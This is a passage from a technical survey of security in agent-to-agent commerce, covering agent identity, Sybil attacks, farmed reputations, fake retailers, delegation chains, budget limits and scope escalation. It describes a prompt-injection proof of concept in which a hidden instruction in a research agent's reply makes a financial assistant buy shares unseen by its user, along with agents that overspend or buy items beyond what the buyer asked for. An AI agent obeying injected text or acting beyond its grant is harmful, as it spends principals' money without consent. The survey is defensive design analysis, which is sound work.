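Aviv and colleagues list several ways to lose control of a key. An attacker may take it from the memory of a compromised machine. A program may generate it with too little randomness, or briefly hold it unprotected before moving it into secure hardware. Developers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in published code. Even without any theft, a verifier that does not check which role a key belongs to can accept one role's signature as another's.

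Generating keys inside secure hardware prevents the simplest kinds of copying, but malicious software on the same machine may still be able to get the hardware to sign something. Each key should therefore serve only one role, and deterministic code should inspect data before the key signs it. A valid signature shows only that somebody used the key, and the person it identifies may not have approved what was signed.

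### A different model behind the same identity

An agent's software can change while its keys stay the same. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who registers a valid identity, earns a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. A developer raised the same concern in a discussion of *ERC-8004*, a draft Ethereum standard for agent registries, objecting that an agent's signature does not cover its language model, although agents with different models can behave very differently. Louck's tests support this, since some models always paid the attacker and others never did. An honest operator who upgrades a model could therefore make an agent much easier to deceive without realising it.

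Ramil and colleagues propose storing a hash of the model in the identity record and having a monitor compare the agent's behaviour with what that model should do. The hash identifies a file, but an outsider can't see which file the operator has loaded. The behavioural check doesn't need that access, but it can only detect differences in what it measures, so it would miss a malicious model that behaves normally until it encounters a particular camera listing. Some processors can attest to the software they are running, but Ramil and colleagues leave such hardware out so that their scheme will work on ordinary machines.

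Zou and colleagues give each of their four elements its own signature, so someone who takes over an operator's servers could no longer claim that a different developer wrote the agent, or pass off another code package as the approved one. But the paper only presents the design, leaving detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications.

A marketplace cannot yet rely on any of these methods to identify the model a seller is running. It can require sellers to declare model changes, start a new rating history after each one, and send test orders at unpredictable times. The spending cap limits the loss if a changed model goes undetected.

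### Why new identities are hard to count

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur asked how members of a network who know one another only through messages could tell whether two identities belong to different parties.

One way to limit multiple identities is to make each identity solve a computing problem that takes an ordinary machine all the available time. An attacker can then maintain only as many identities as its computing power allows, though one with a hundred times the ordinary resources can still pass as a hundred parties. The test must reach all identities at the same time, because otherwise one machine can answer for them in turn.

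The other method is to accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. But an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about coordination and equal resources.

Software agents make the assumptions even harder to satisfy. An operator can copy an agent in seconds, and the copy needs only a new key. Ramil and colleagues therefore assume that an adversary can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost.

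*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) presents an economic model of a community whose members meet repeatedly and can change their names for free. A cheat can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name, so members have to treat newcomers with suspicion, or cheating would carry no penalty. This disadvantages honest newcomers, who are distrusted until they have built up a record.

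In an agent marketplace, that might mean low limits and delayed payment for every new camera seller. Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to reduce this burden: an entry fee and an authority that gives each person only one name. The entry fee is the basis for deposits, and the naming authority comes up again in the argument about privacy.

### Farmed reputations and the size of a deposit

A case from March 2026 shows how cheaply a seller can buy a reputation. Agoragentic, a marketplace where agents sell services to other agents, published an account of an attack that began two days after the marketplace launched. A seller called Revenue Cell 27b3 listed 15 services at one cent per call. In less than four hours, 30 buyer accounts under the same control called those services 6,039 times, which was 96% of all calls on the platform. Four of the accounts appeared within two seconds of one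 another. The seller passed the 100 successful calls required for the platform's "Audited" status.

The money mostly moved between the attacker's own wallets. Agoragentic credited the seller with 95% of each one-cent payment, so the real cost was the 5% that the platform kept. The 100 calls needed for the status therefore cost five cents, and the whole campaign cost about $3. When Agoragentic banned the seller, it confiscated a $5 deposit and whatever remained in the wallets. Agoragentic reports no loss to other users, but it had been quoting inflated sales figures in its own assessments.

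Reviewing the listings could not have prevented this attack, because they met the criteria and the services returned valid responses. The pattern was visible only in who bought the services. Agoragentic had already written software to detect groups of accounts created together, but nobody had connected it to the scheduler, and a manual audit found the attack instead.

Some of the repairs are weaker than Agoragentic suggests. It now counts only successful calls towards a seller's status, but nearly all of the fake calls were successful. It also excludes banned accounts from its public figures, which helps only after somebody has identified them. It suggests requiring several different buyers as a next step, but this would not stop someone with 30 accounts. The detectors, which now run every five minutes, are the more useful change. Agoragentic is the only source for these events, and its call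 counts for six waves of accounts add up to 6,052 rather than 6,039.

A deposit makes an identity expensive only for those who misuse it. Let *G* be the amount a dishonest seller gains from one identity, *D* the deposit, and *p* the probability that the marketplace detects the fraud and takes the deposit. If the seller keeps the gain even when caught, the average profit per identity is

*G* − *pD*

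and fraud loses money only if *pD* is greater than *G*.

Suppose a seller takes $50 for a camera and ships nothing. With a $100 deposit and a one-in-four chance of losing it, the expected penalty is $25, so the seller makes $25 on average from each identity. A thousand identities would make about $25,000. Raising the deposit to $240 brings the expected penalty to $60, so the seller loses $10 on average per identity. Keeping the $100 deposit but raising the chance of losing it to 60% has the same effect.

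The gain, *G*, must include everything the seller can earn under the identity before detection. If the seller can take ten orders before the first complaint, *G* is $500, and even at a 60% chance of forfeiture the deposit must exceed $833. Few small sellers would pay that. The marketplace can require a smaller deposit if it limits a new seller to one or two unfinished orders or holds the payment until delivery, since both reduce *G*. The deposit must also stay locked until buyers have had time to complain, or the seller can withdraw it first.

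Honest sellers also have their money tied up and could lose it through a mistaken ruling. An attacker could use more Sybil identities to influence that ruling, which is a dispute-resolution problem.

An established reputation works like a deposit because a seller caught cheating loses the future sales it would have brought. That holds only if the reputation was hard to earn. At Agoragentic, replacing a lost "Audited" status would have cost five cents and another $5 deposit. Ratings should therefore count for more when they come from buyers who have paid a substantial fee, have a verified identity or a long record with unrelated sellers.

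### Fake retailers

When a marketplace judges unknown sellers on their records, a fraudster can exploit a good record by impersonating the seller who earned it. Vorniceanu reports that the British scam-detection service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT to recommend popular bags from the retailer Russell & Bromley. The answer included products and prices, but several of the sources it cited were fraudulent sites posing as the retailer. Shoppers who followed the links lost money and exposed their payment details.

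The retailer had gone into administration in January 2026, and Next had taken it over. Shoppers and language models therefore had no separate official website to check the others against. The security firm Huntress confirmed in March 2026 that scammers publish fake pages so that AI tools will cite them.

People made the payments in this case, but an agent could make the same mistake earlier and with less chance of correction. Suppose the camera buyer asks for a particular retailer and the shopping agent finds a fake site. The agent adds the site to the list of allowed merchants. The buyer sees a familiar name on the trusted surface and approves. The fake shop then signs the checkout with its own key. All the signatures are valid, and the credential provider finds that the payee is approved.

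Payment companies have concentrated on the opposite problem, showing merchants that an agent is legitimate. Vorniceanu finds almost no equivalent for checking the merchants that an AI tool recommends. The closest is Visa's Agentic Directory, which lists merchants that Visa has verified and determines where agents on Visa's infrastructure may buy. Visa's Agent Score tests whether a website can handle purchases by agents, so a fake shop could do well on it.

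Sales platforms such as Shopify check merchants when they join, so an agent that buys only through them inherits those checks. PayPal similarly relies on existing membership and has automatically enrolled millions of its merchants for purchases through AI tools. Acquirers, the firms that process card payments for merchants, also have to examine a merchant's website when they take the merchant on. Vorniceanu suggests they may need to keep examining it, because a site can change after approval.

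For the camera purchase, the check is best done before the buyer signs. The shopping agent should look up the retailer in a directory of verified merchants, and the trusted surface should show the legal name and web address from that directory rather than from the search result. If the retailer isn't listed, the buyer should learn that before approving the purchase. This will inconvenience small genuine shops, which are the least likely to be listed.

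### Sellers hidden behind a marketplace

A genuine marketplace can also hide the responsible seller behind its own name and signature, a practice Aviv and colleagues call marketplace fronting. A seller removed for fraud can then return under another internal account, and buyers and their agents will still see the same marketplace name.

To prevent this, the marketplace can include a stable seller identifier in each checkout and have the seller sign the offer as well. A shopping agent could then refuse sellers with no history, or limit how much it spends with them. An identifier that works only within that marketplace would address most of the concern an operator may have about revealing its suppliers to competitors, provided the operator keeps a verified record of which seller each identifier belongs to.

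Shared systems can mix up the firms behind a platform even when each has a proper name. In Aviv and colleagues' demonstration, one credential provider serves many merchants (its tenants). It stores approved payment tokens under a transaction reference but does not record which merchant each token belongs to. A small merchant collects references and submits them through its own legitimate connection. When the provider finds a matching approval, it returns a token that belongs to a rival's customer. The provider's log records only that the platform issued a credential.

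The provider knows which merchant is calling but never compares that merchant with the owner of the token, so one merchant can use another's token without forging an identity. Each stored entry should name its tenant, and the provider should refuse requests from any other tenant. Aviv and colleagues also recommend separate keys for each tenant and logs that name the tenant as well as the platform. Without those names, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what happened if a dispute arises later.

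### What the main identity schemes prove

Three kinds of scheme now offer to identify agents. They start from different sources of trust, and none of them answers all four questions.

**Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol** relies on the signed web requests mentioned earlier. Websites have traditionally identified automated visitors by a software name and network address, which visitors can falsify, as Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* notes. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says the merchant's system instead rebuilds the signed data from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. The system compares the result with Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The signature expires and cannot be reused.

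A successful check rules out most impostors who don't have a stolen key. The merchant still has to trust Visa's approval process, and the signature on the request does not show which model the agent is running now. The protocol also describes signatures for recognising the customer and for payment, but recognising the customer does not establish that they wanted this camera.

**Decentralized identifiers** (DIDs), which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised, require no central company. In the form Ramil and colleagues describe, an agent's owner creates the identifier from a public key. The identifier leads to a document that lists the agent's public keys and network addresses, and the agent uses a signature to show that it controls the matching private key. Anyone can create another identifier, so a DID alone gives no protection against Sybil attacks. An owner can add verifiable credentials,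 which are claims signed by someone else, such as a company registry that confirms the owner's legal name. How reliable those claims are depends on how well the issuer checks them.

**ERC-8004** uses a blockchain to publish a common list of agents and the ratings they receive. Secondary descriptions of it differ. Mao and colleagues, for instance, attribute spending limits and token transfers to it. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the text of the standard, contains no spending limits and explicitly leaves payments out. It defines three registries:

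- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. Anyone can register an agent, and the owner can transfer the identity to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from 0 to 100. When an agent accepts a task, it signs a permission for the client to rate it.
- The validation registry records checks by independent validators, who may repeat the work or examine a cryptographic proof. Their incentives and penalties are outside the standard.

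Requiring an agent's permission to rate it keeps strangers from posting ratings, but also lets a dishonest agent choose its reviewers. According to the standard, Sybil attacks remain possible, and registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The standard leaves other services to decide which reviewers to trust. Because identities are transferable, a fraudster can also buy an agent with good ratings instead of earning them.

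Deployed versions now differ from this text in some respects. The skills.sh developer guide *Managing agent identity* describes a contract that accepts signed numbers instead of scores from 0 to 100 and refuses ratings from an agent's owner. This prevents the simplest form of self-rating, but the owner can still rate the agent from a second account.

Links to the outside world are similarly weak. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left users to check whether a registered web domain matched the agent's own card. One participant in the proposal's discussion pointed out that somebody could register a non-existent agent under another organisation's domain. Anyone who looked at the domain could detect this, but the contract could not. A companion draft on Ethereum's proposals site would have verification services test an agent's web address and examine its wallet's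 history. An attacker with a working server and some past transactions could pass both tests.

The number of registered agents is therefore a poor measure of the number of participants. RNWY, which sells a trust service for these registries, reports more than 24,000 registrations in the first week after the launch on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. An analysis on Ethereum's research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that ownership was heavily concentrated, that some owners had registered agents in batches, and that agents rarely rated one another.

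| Scheme | What a successful check proves | Software now running | Responsible principal | One party or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The holder of an approved agent's key signed this recent request | Unproved | Depends on Visa's vetting | Unproved to the merchant |
| Decentralized identifier | The agent controls a particular private key | Unproved | Needs a credential from a trusted issuer | Unproved |
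| ERC-8004 | A blockchain account owns this agent number and its linked file | Unproved unless a suitable validator checks it | Shows an account, which need not lead to a legal person | Unproved |

The schemes can work together. A seller's agent might have an ERC-8004 entry that points to a DID, with a credential from a company registry attached. That would identify the seller and the key, but the buyer would still know little about the model and would have to rely on the company registry to tell real firms from shell companies.

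### Whether agents should be tied to legal persons

Requiring a verified legal person behind every agent would close several of these gaps. Mao and colleagues derive such an arrangement from international guidance on cryptocurrency services. Anyone deploying an agent would have to pass bank-style identity checks, and their legal identity would be tied to the agent's DID. The platform operator would monitor transactions for money laundering. An attacker would then need a thousand legal identities to make a thousand agents appear to have different owners.

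The objection to linking agents to verified identities is that it would make ordinary purchases traceable. If an agent uses one identifier everywhere, anyone who sees it in two places can connect a camera order with a medical purchase or a political donation. A leak of the list that links identifiers to names would expose past and future purchases. A public blockchain makes this worse because nobody can delete its records, and the Ethereum standard presents that permanence as an advantage for auditing. People without accepted identity documents might also be unable to use an agent at all.

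Defenders of legal identity can reply that checking a name does not require publishing it. An issuer can verify a person once and sign a credential. The person's agent can then disclose only the claim that a merchant needs, such as that a verified person is responsible for the agent, and can use a different identifier with each merchant. Friedman and Resnick proposed a stronger version, in which an authority gives each person one pseudonym per community. The authority signs the pseudonym without seeing it, so even the authority cannot connect it to the person. A banned seller could not return to that marketplace under a new pseudonym.

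This answers the objection well for Sybil attacks but only partly for fraud. A marketplace can exclude an untraceable pseudonym and take its deposit, but it cannot recover a larger loss from an unknown person. Recovering that loss requires someone who can reveal the person's name under agreed conditions, and that party could misuse the power or lose the data. Privacy also depends on technical details. AP2 mandates can hide individual claims by hashing them with random values, but Aviv and colleagues list weak random values as a threat because they would let observers link records that should stay separate.

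A recoverable legal identity is easiest to justify for sellers, who take the money and may disappear before delivery. The camera buyer's wallet provider already has the buyer's details, so the shop can rely on the provider's confirmation without receiving a permanent identifier for the buyer or the agent.

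## Delegation: proving that an agent may act for someone

A shop that has correctly identified a buyer's agent must still confirm that the agent may spend the buyer's money. An agent that bought a camera last week has the same key and operator today, but if the buyer's mandate has expired, the agent has no right to buy another.

In AP2, the open mandate links the agent to the person it acts for by naming the agent's key. In nine of the 48 threats that Aviv and colleagues list, an attacker gets a verifier to attribute a mandate, checkout or receipt to the wrong authority. Some of these attacks require a stolen key, but others do not.

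### What makes a chain of grants valid

The shopping agent may delegate parts of its job, for example by having one sub-agent compare prices and another complete the checkout. Authority then passes from the buyer to the shopping agent, and then to the checkout agent, in a sequence of grants called a delegation chain. Delegation forgery means getting a verifier to accept authority that the principal never granted to the party using it. An attacker can do this without forging a signature if the verifier omits any of several checks.

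| Condition on every grant | What an attacker can do if nobody checks it |
|---|---|
| Someone who holds the authority signed it | Write a grant in the buyer's name, or sign away a budget that the signer never had |
| It names its recipient | Copy another agent's grant and use it |
| It narrows or preserves the scope | Turn a $50 limit into $500, or drop the list of allowed shops |
| It has not expired | Pay for a new camera with last month's grant |
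| Nobody has revoked it | Go on spending after the buyer has cancelled the order |

A genuine signature meets only half of the first condition, because the signer may not have the authority it grants. For example, a seller's agent can sign a grant to spend the buyer's $50 without having any authority over that money. To check a signer's authority, the verifier has to examine the previous grant, and so on back to the buyer.

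*AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do while they run, has the verifier start with the last grant and work back to the root, checking the signature, the narrowing of scope and the revocation status at each step. The chain is valid only if every grant in it is valid at the same moment, so an earlier successful check does not count. *AgentCap* also sets rules for which types of agent may delegate to which others, and how many times. These rules catch grants that are properly signed and narrow but go to an agent that should never have received any authority, a problem the table leaves out.

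The rule that a grant may narrow authority but never widen it is attenuation. Let *S*₁ be the set of actions open to the first agent in a chain, *S*₂ the set open to the second, and so on. Attenuation requires each set to be a subset of the one before:

*S*ₖ ⊆ … ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) derives by induction that if no single grant can add an action, no sequence of grants can.

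The first grant in the chain needs separate protection because there is no earlier grant to check it against. One threat Aviv and colleagues list is a hijacked consent screen, where the buyer approves a decoy while the software signs a different mandate. Every later grant can then be valid even though the buyer never approved that mandate. The defence is for the trusted surface to sign exactly the data it displayed.

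### Bearer tokens, bound tokens and macaroons

Software usually represents a grant as a token, data that the agent sends with its request. A bearer token works for whoever presents it, like a cinema ticket. If the checkout agent's bearer token ends up in a log, anyone who reads the log can use it.

A token bound to a key contains the recipient's public key, and the recipient has to sign each request with the matching private key, so a copy of the token is useless on its own. AP2's open mandates work this way. The binding makes it harder for the agent to pass the job on, because it must either share its private key, which defeats the purpose, or issue a further grant that names the sub-agent's key. Issuing a further grant is safe, but it works only if the verifier can check a chain of grants.

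Much of the web uses OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. According to Okta, which sells identity software, the holder of a traditional OAuth token cannot restrict it further without going back to the server that issued it. Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

They rely on a keyed hash, here written H(key, text), which turns a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the camera buyer's credential provider issues a macaroon and keeps a secret key, *K*:

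1. The provider computes *c*₀ = H(*K*, "purchase 17") and then *c*₁ = H(*c*₀, "at most $50"). It gives the shopping agent the two texts and *c*₁, but keeps *c*₀.
2. The shopping agent wants the checkout agent to buy only from Shop A and before 6 p.m. It computes *c*₂ = H(*c*₁, "only from Shop A") and *c*₃ = H(*c*₂, "before 6 p.m."). It passes on the four texts and *c*₃.
3. The checkout agent presents the texts and *c*₃ with its payment request. The provider repeats the whole calculation from *K*, confirms that it arrives at *c*₃, and tests the request against every restriction.

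The checkout agent cannot validly delete "only from Shop A", because computing the new final code requires *c*₁, which it never received. It can add "at most $80", but the limit remains $50 because the provider enforces all the restrictions together. The construction therefore enforces attenuation without any contact with the provider until the payment.

Macaroons have weaknesses too. A basic one is still a bearer token, so the shopping agent should add a restriction that lets only the holder of a particular key use it. Anyone who verifies the token needs *K*, which would also let them create new ones, so the provider cannot safely share *K* with every shop. The codes also do not record who added each restriction, which would be useful to know in a dispute. Biscuits, a later format, replace the secret key with public-key signatures, so any shop can verify a token without being able to issue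 one. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, builds on Biscuits and has a simple form in which the user fills in a list of tools, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry time.

Okta reports that no major identity provider natively supports macaroons or Biscuits. Okta has an interest in the comparison because it offers a substitute that stores and narrows permissions on its own server. Such a server can revoke permissions immediately, but permissions cannot be narrowed when it is unreachable.

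### How three $50 limits add up to $150

Suppose the shopping agent gives each of three sub-agents a token with a $50 limit and tells them to look for a camera in different shops. Each token obeys attenuation, since $50 is no more than the agent's own limit. If all three buy a camera, the buyer pays $150.

The subset rule fails here because money, unlike permission, is used up. Any number of agents can hold permission to visit Shop A, but only one can spend the last dollar. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that checking a token without contacting anyone cannot determine which agent can spend it. *AIP* acknowledges this limitation. Its budgets are ceilings for each token, and the software that runs the agents has to track the total. The problem is common enough that an earlier study, which Zhu and Wang cite, catalogued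 63 budget overruns in production systems.

The repair is a condition on the sum. If an agent has a budget *B*, gives its sub-agents *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on up to *b*ₙ, and keeps *r* for itself, then

*r* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

must hold for every agent that delegates. It must also hold where branches of the work rejoin. If two sub-agents send a reviewer the same $50 grant, the reviewer has $50 to spend and not $100.

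*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, enforces the condition by reserving each sub-agent's limit from what its parent has left. It also requires the human principal to sign for every new sub-agent, a strict rule that would prevent the camera agent from enlisting help once the buyer has gone offline. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has the surrounding infrastructure keep the running totals, including those for irreversible actions and computing cost, and agents cannot alter them. This is sensible because an agent that has followed an injected instruction can't be relied on to keep accurate totals.

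A program that allocates a principal's budget among workers can allow too many payments even when each allocation looks correct at the time. Zhu and Wang describe a principal who authorizes two paid actions, one for worker A and one for worker B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, and after a while the program treats A as failed and returns A's share to the pool. B spends that share, and then A's original payment goes through, so the principal has paid for three actions.

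They therefore keep the amount of an uncertain payment set aside until authenticated evidence shows that the payment succeeded or never happened. Elapsed time does not count as evidence. If a $20 payment from the camera budget receives no reply, the agents have $30 left to spend. If the evidence never arrives, the system permanently writes off that $20 of spending authority.

Enforcing a total also has drawbacks in normal operation. The budget can be divided in advance. If the three sub-agents get $20, $20 and $10, they cannot overspend, but none of them can buy a $45 camera that the buyer would have been happy with. Alternatively, every sub-agent can check one central record before paying, which adds a delay and stops all purchases when the record is unreachable. Zhu and Wang show that no design avoids this choice. When two sub-agents lose contact, neither can tell whether the other has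 just spent the shared money, so any rule that lets one of them go ahead will sometimes let both go ahead.

The central record is the better choice for the camera. A single credential provider already checks every payment under the open mandate, so it can also keep the total. Aviv and colleagues require verifiers to respect cumulative limits whenever one open mandate covers several purchases. To do this, the provider must handle simultaneous requests one at a time. The more elaborate scheme becomes worthwhile when sub-agents pay through several providers.

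Zhu and Wang tested their scheme more thoroughly than most designers in this area. They ran a model checker over a bounded set of cases, explored the same rules with a separate program, and crashed two database processes mid-transaction. Spending stayed within the budget in every sequence they tried, and the tests detected faults they had planted, including the premature refund. They did not test it with live language models or in a production system. Their proofs also assume that every payment passes through a trustworthy gateway, so an agent with access to a second payment card would escape the limit.

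### The confused deputy

Even when grants meet every condition so far, including the limit on the total, an agent can still use them for something nobody authorized. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a company directory, so the operating system let it write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

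The user had no right to the billing file, and the compiler's right to it was meant for another purpose. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company's permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the output. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using. Checking for suspicious file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might legitimately write there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to select one of its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

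Hardy argued for capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file without already having one. With plain file names, anybody who knew the billing file's name could ask the compiler to write to it, and the compiler's own permission allowed the write.

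Shopping agents are deputies too, because they read text from strangers while holding a buyer's permission to pay. Okta describes a proof of concept from the security research group Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news and received a reply containing a hidden instruction. The assistant then bought ten shares, while its user saw only a news summary. By Okta's own account, the financial assistant placed the order with a permission it legitimately held, so narrowing the research agent's token would not have prevented the purchase. Okta nevertheless attributes the purchase partly to missing attenuation and argues that a narrower token would have made the research agent's attempt to trade fail.

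Capabilities alone would not have helped either. Hardy's compiler used the wrong authority because it could not tell its authorities apart, whereas a language model that follows an injected instruction may explicitly choose the wrong one. Code outside the model has to control which permission may accompany which request. Okta also recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the agent cannot reach, which would have stopped the trade. The camera buyer is offline, so the limits in the signed mandate have to take the place of confirmation.

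### A credential provider as the deputy

The look-alike quoting tool described in the identity section led to the same kind of confused deputy problem. The competing camera store used the transaction identifiers it had collected to call functions reserved for the credential provider, and the provider complied.

Aviv and colleagues trace this to a gap in AP2, which records each party's role in signed mandates and receipts but not in tool calls. The provider therefore had only the channel to rely on. Like the name of the billing file, the transaction identifier pointed to something without showing that the caller had any right to it, and the provider used its own authority to carry out the request.

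The competitor had to run a tool server on the shared layer, as merchants there normally do, and know roughly how the platform was arranged, but it did not need a stolen key. The platform then signed each call under its own identity, so its records did not show which merchant had made the request.

Besides fixed tool names and signed calls, Aviv and colleagues recommend that providers run a reserved function only when the caller has a capability token issued for that caller and that transaction. The signature would identify the competitor as a merchant, but the provider would still have to apply a rule that merchants may not request credentials. The token is a safeguard in case that rule is missing or wrong. The rule could well be missing, since the most common cause of Louck's findings was that platforms authenticated callers without checking their permissions. Aviv and colleagues ran the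 attack only on their own testbed, so it is not known whether any commercial provider works this way.

### Revocation across organisations

Suppose a buyer cancels an order after the shopping agent has passed its authority to a checkout agent at another firm. Cancelling does not change the token proving that authority, so a verifier that checks the token without contacting anyone cannot tell from it that the buyer has cancelled.

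*AgentCap* requires a revocation check on every grant at each use. When the grants come from several firms, the verifier needs an up-to-date answer from each one. If one firm's service is down, the verifier can refuse the payment, which lets an attacker block purchases by disabling that service, or accept it and risk honouring a cancelled grant. Short expiry times make this choice matter less. For a small purchase, the buyer can also cancel at the credential provider, since every payment must go through it. Cancelling stops only later payments, so a payment already under way needs a refund.

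In InterSAGE, the identity design by Zou and colleagues, an agent that creates a child agent asks a trusted component, the kernel, to arrange a new identity card for the child with a subset of the parent's permissions. The child's card cannot outlast the parent's, and the chain of cards has a maximum length. InterSAGE handles revocation through a registry. Revoking one card invalidates every card below it, because a verifier that follows the chain upwards will reach the revoked one.

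Zou and colleagues describe this revocation as atomic, meaning that it takes effect on all the descendants at once. That is plausible with one central registry, but the design also allows a federation of registries, where a revocation takes time to spread. They suggest storing registry answers locally to save time and sending out revocation notices, but after a revocation, a stored answer is wrong until the notice arrives.

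Their design adds two useful limits at the top of the chain. The developer declares the most that an agent may ever do, and the operator selects a subset of this, so a thief with the operator's credentials cannot exceed the developer's limit. The kernel checks the narrowing by comparing the child's permissions with its parent's when it creates the child. Zou and colleagues say that cryptography enforces the narrowing, but a signature cannot compare two lists of permissions. Their security analysis assumes that nobody has compromised the kernel. Having the verifier repeat the comparison at each use, as in *AgentCap*, would reduce the dependence on the kernel.

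The design fits a company's internal agents better than a marketplace. A child agent has to belong to the same organisation as its parent, so the camera agent could not delegate to another firm's checkout agent. It could open a session with that agent, but the session includes only permissions that both already hold, so an outside specialist without permission to pay would not gain it. The subset rule also does not limit the total amount granted across child agents, so three of them could each receive the same $50 permission. Zou and colleagues have published no tests of the design.

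### Who answers for a long chain

When a purchase goes wrong after several handovers, each firm can blame the next. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose ways to prevent this in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. The paper is a conceptual framework without experiments.

The basic rule is that responsibility follows the contracts. If the buyer's agent hires firm B and B hires firm C, the buyer's side holds B responsible for the whole job, and B seeks compensation from C. B checks C's work and passes on signed evidence of the check. The buyer's agent then has to verify B's own work and confirm that B checked C's. This spares the buyer from inspecting firms they have never heard of, and B does not have to open its supplier's systems to a customer. The rule depends on B being competent to judge C and solvent enough to pay.

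For long delegation chains, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Software has no money of its own, so in practice the operator would have to accept the liability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AP2 mandate could help by capping the possible loss. The cap covers what the agents spend, though, and would not limit the harm if a sub-agent leaked the buyer's address.

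The paper acknowledges that stopping to ask has drawbacks. People who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading, and a person who has no real control may end up in the chain merely to take the blame. This is likely to happen to a buyer who has gone offline to avoid supervising a $50 purchase. Holding the operator liable suits such a purchase better, and the buyer's approval can be kept for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

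Tomašev and colleagues outline Delegation Capability Tokens, based on macaroons or Biscuits, to carry the permissions. Each party in a chain would add its own restrictions to the token. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would automatically cancel its active tokens throughout the chain. This would contain a compromised agent quickly, but rivals could abuse it. The paper lists false complaints against competitors among its threats, and a few well-timed ones could cancel an honest seller's orders. A marketplace that adopts the idea should suspend new grants when an agent's score falls, but require firmer evidence before it cancels purchases under way.

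## Scope: how agents come to do more than they were authorized to do

Scope escalation occurs when an agent acts, or gains authority to act, beyond what its principal meant to allow. This can happen even when a valid chain of grants shows that the agent received some authority from the buyer. The agent may exceed that authority, or the authority may be broader than the buyer meant.

### Reachable, granted and intended scope

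Distinguishing three kinds of scope helps to locate the fault when an agent exceeds its authority. Reachable scope is everything the agent can technically do with its tools, keys and accounts, given what other parties will accept from it. Granted scope is what the principal's mandate permits. Intended scope is what the principal would agree to if they understood what was about to happen. For example, an agent with access to a saved card might be able to spend $2,000, have permission to spend $50, and be acting for a buyer who wants one working camera.

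In a safe arrangement, each set lies inside the next:

reachable ⊆ granted ⊆ intended

A single action by an agent can fall outside the intended scope for only two reasons. Either the grant excluded the action and nobody enforced the grant, or the grant allowed more than was intended. But a buyer can accept several actions separately and still object to them together, so a designer also has to check what the grant allows, and whether it is enforced, for whole sequences of actions.

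| Failure | Shopping case | Where to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enforces the grant | The mandate allows only Shop A, but the credential provider never checks the payee, and the agent pays Shop B | The party that verifies the mandate |
| The grant is wider than the intention | The agent's list of acceptable cameras includes a dummy security camera that cannot take pictures, and the buyer approves the list | The drafting and display of the mandate |
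| Permitted actions combine into a forbidden result | The buyer allows purchases under $50 without approval, and the agent buys a camera body for $45 and its lens for $48 in separate orders | A record that covers both orders |

In some cases, people disagree about whether the agent exceeded its authority. Suppose a $44 camera stores pictures only on a memory card, which the shop sells for $5. The mandate names the shop and the $50 cap but lists no products, and the agent buys both items. One reader will say the card was authorized because the buyer wanted to take pictures, while another will say it wasn't because the buyer asked for one camera and may already own a card.

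The two readers apply different standards. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the user's words strictly require, what the user would prefer, and what the operator's policy allows. The user's words did not strictly require the card, the user would probably prefer to have it, and the operator's policy may or may not allow it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that exceeding an instruction is a breach even if no harm follows, because it takes a decision away from the principal. That favours the strict reading for unattended purchases, especially as the agent could have asked about accessories before the buyer left. Still, the breach is minor, because the card cost $5 and the buyer can return it.

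### Grants that nobody enforces

Thirteen of Louck's 33 findings, the largest class, involve a platform that authenticates callers but does not enforce limits on their authority. Five of these are in CoralOS, two in Fetch.ai's uAgents and six in the AP2 sample code. Louck demonstrated six of the 13 on running software and established the rest from the code.

In CoralOS, the operator chooses a cheap language model for the agents on the server and pays for its use. But a connected agent can name a different model in its request, and the server forwards the request unchanged. In Louck's test, the substituted model cost 10.4 times as much. The agent was authorized to use the server, but nothing limited what it could spend there. Louck counts this fault twice because it occurs in two parts of the code. The server should replace the agent's choice with the configured model.

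In AP2's Python sample, the credential provider checks that a request includes a valid mandate but doesn't check who sent the request. Any agent with a copy of the mandate could obtain the payment credential. The Go version checks the caller against a list of approved callers, which is the right fix.

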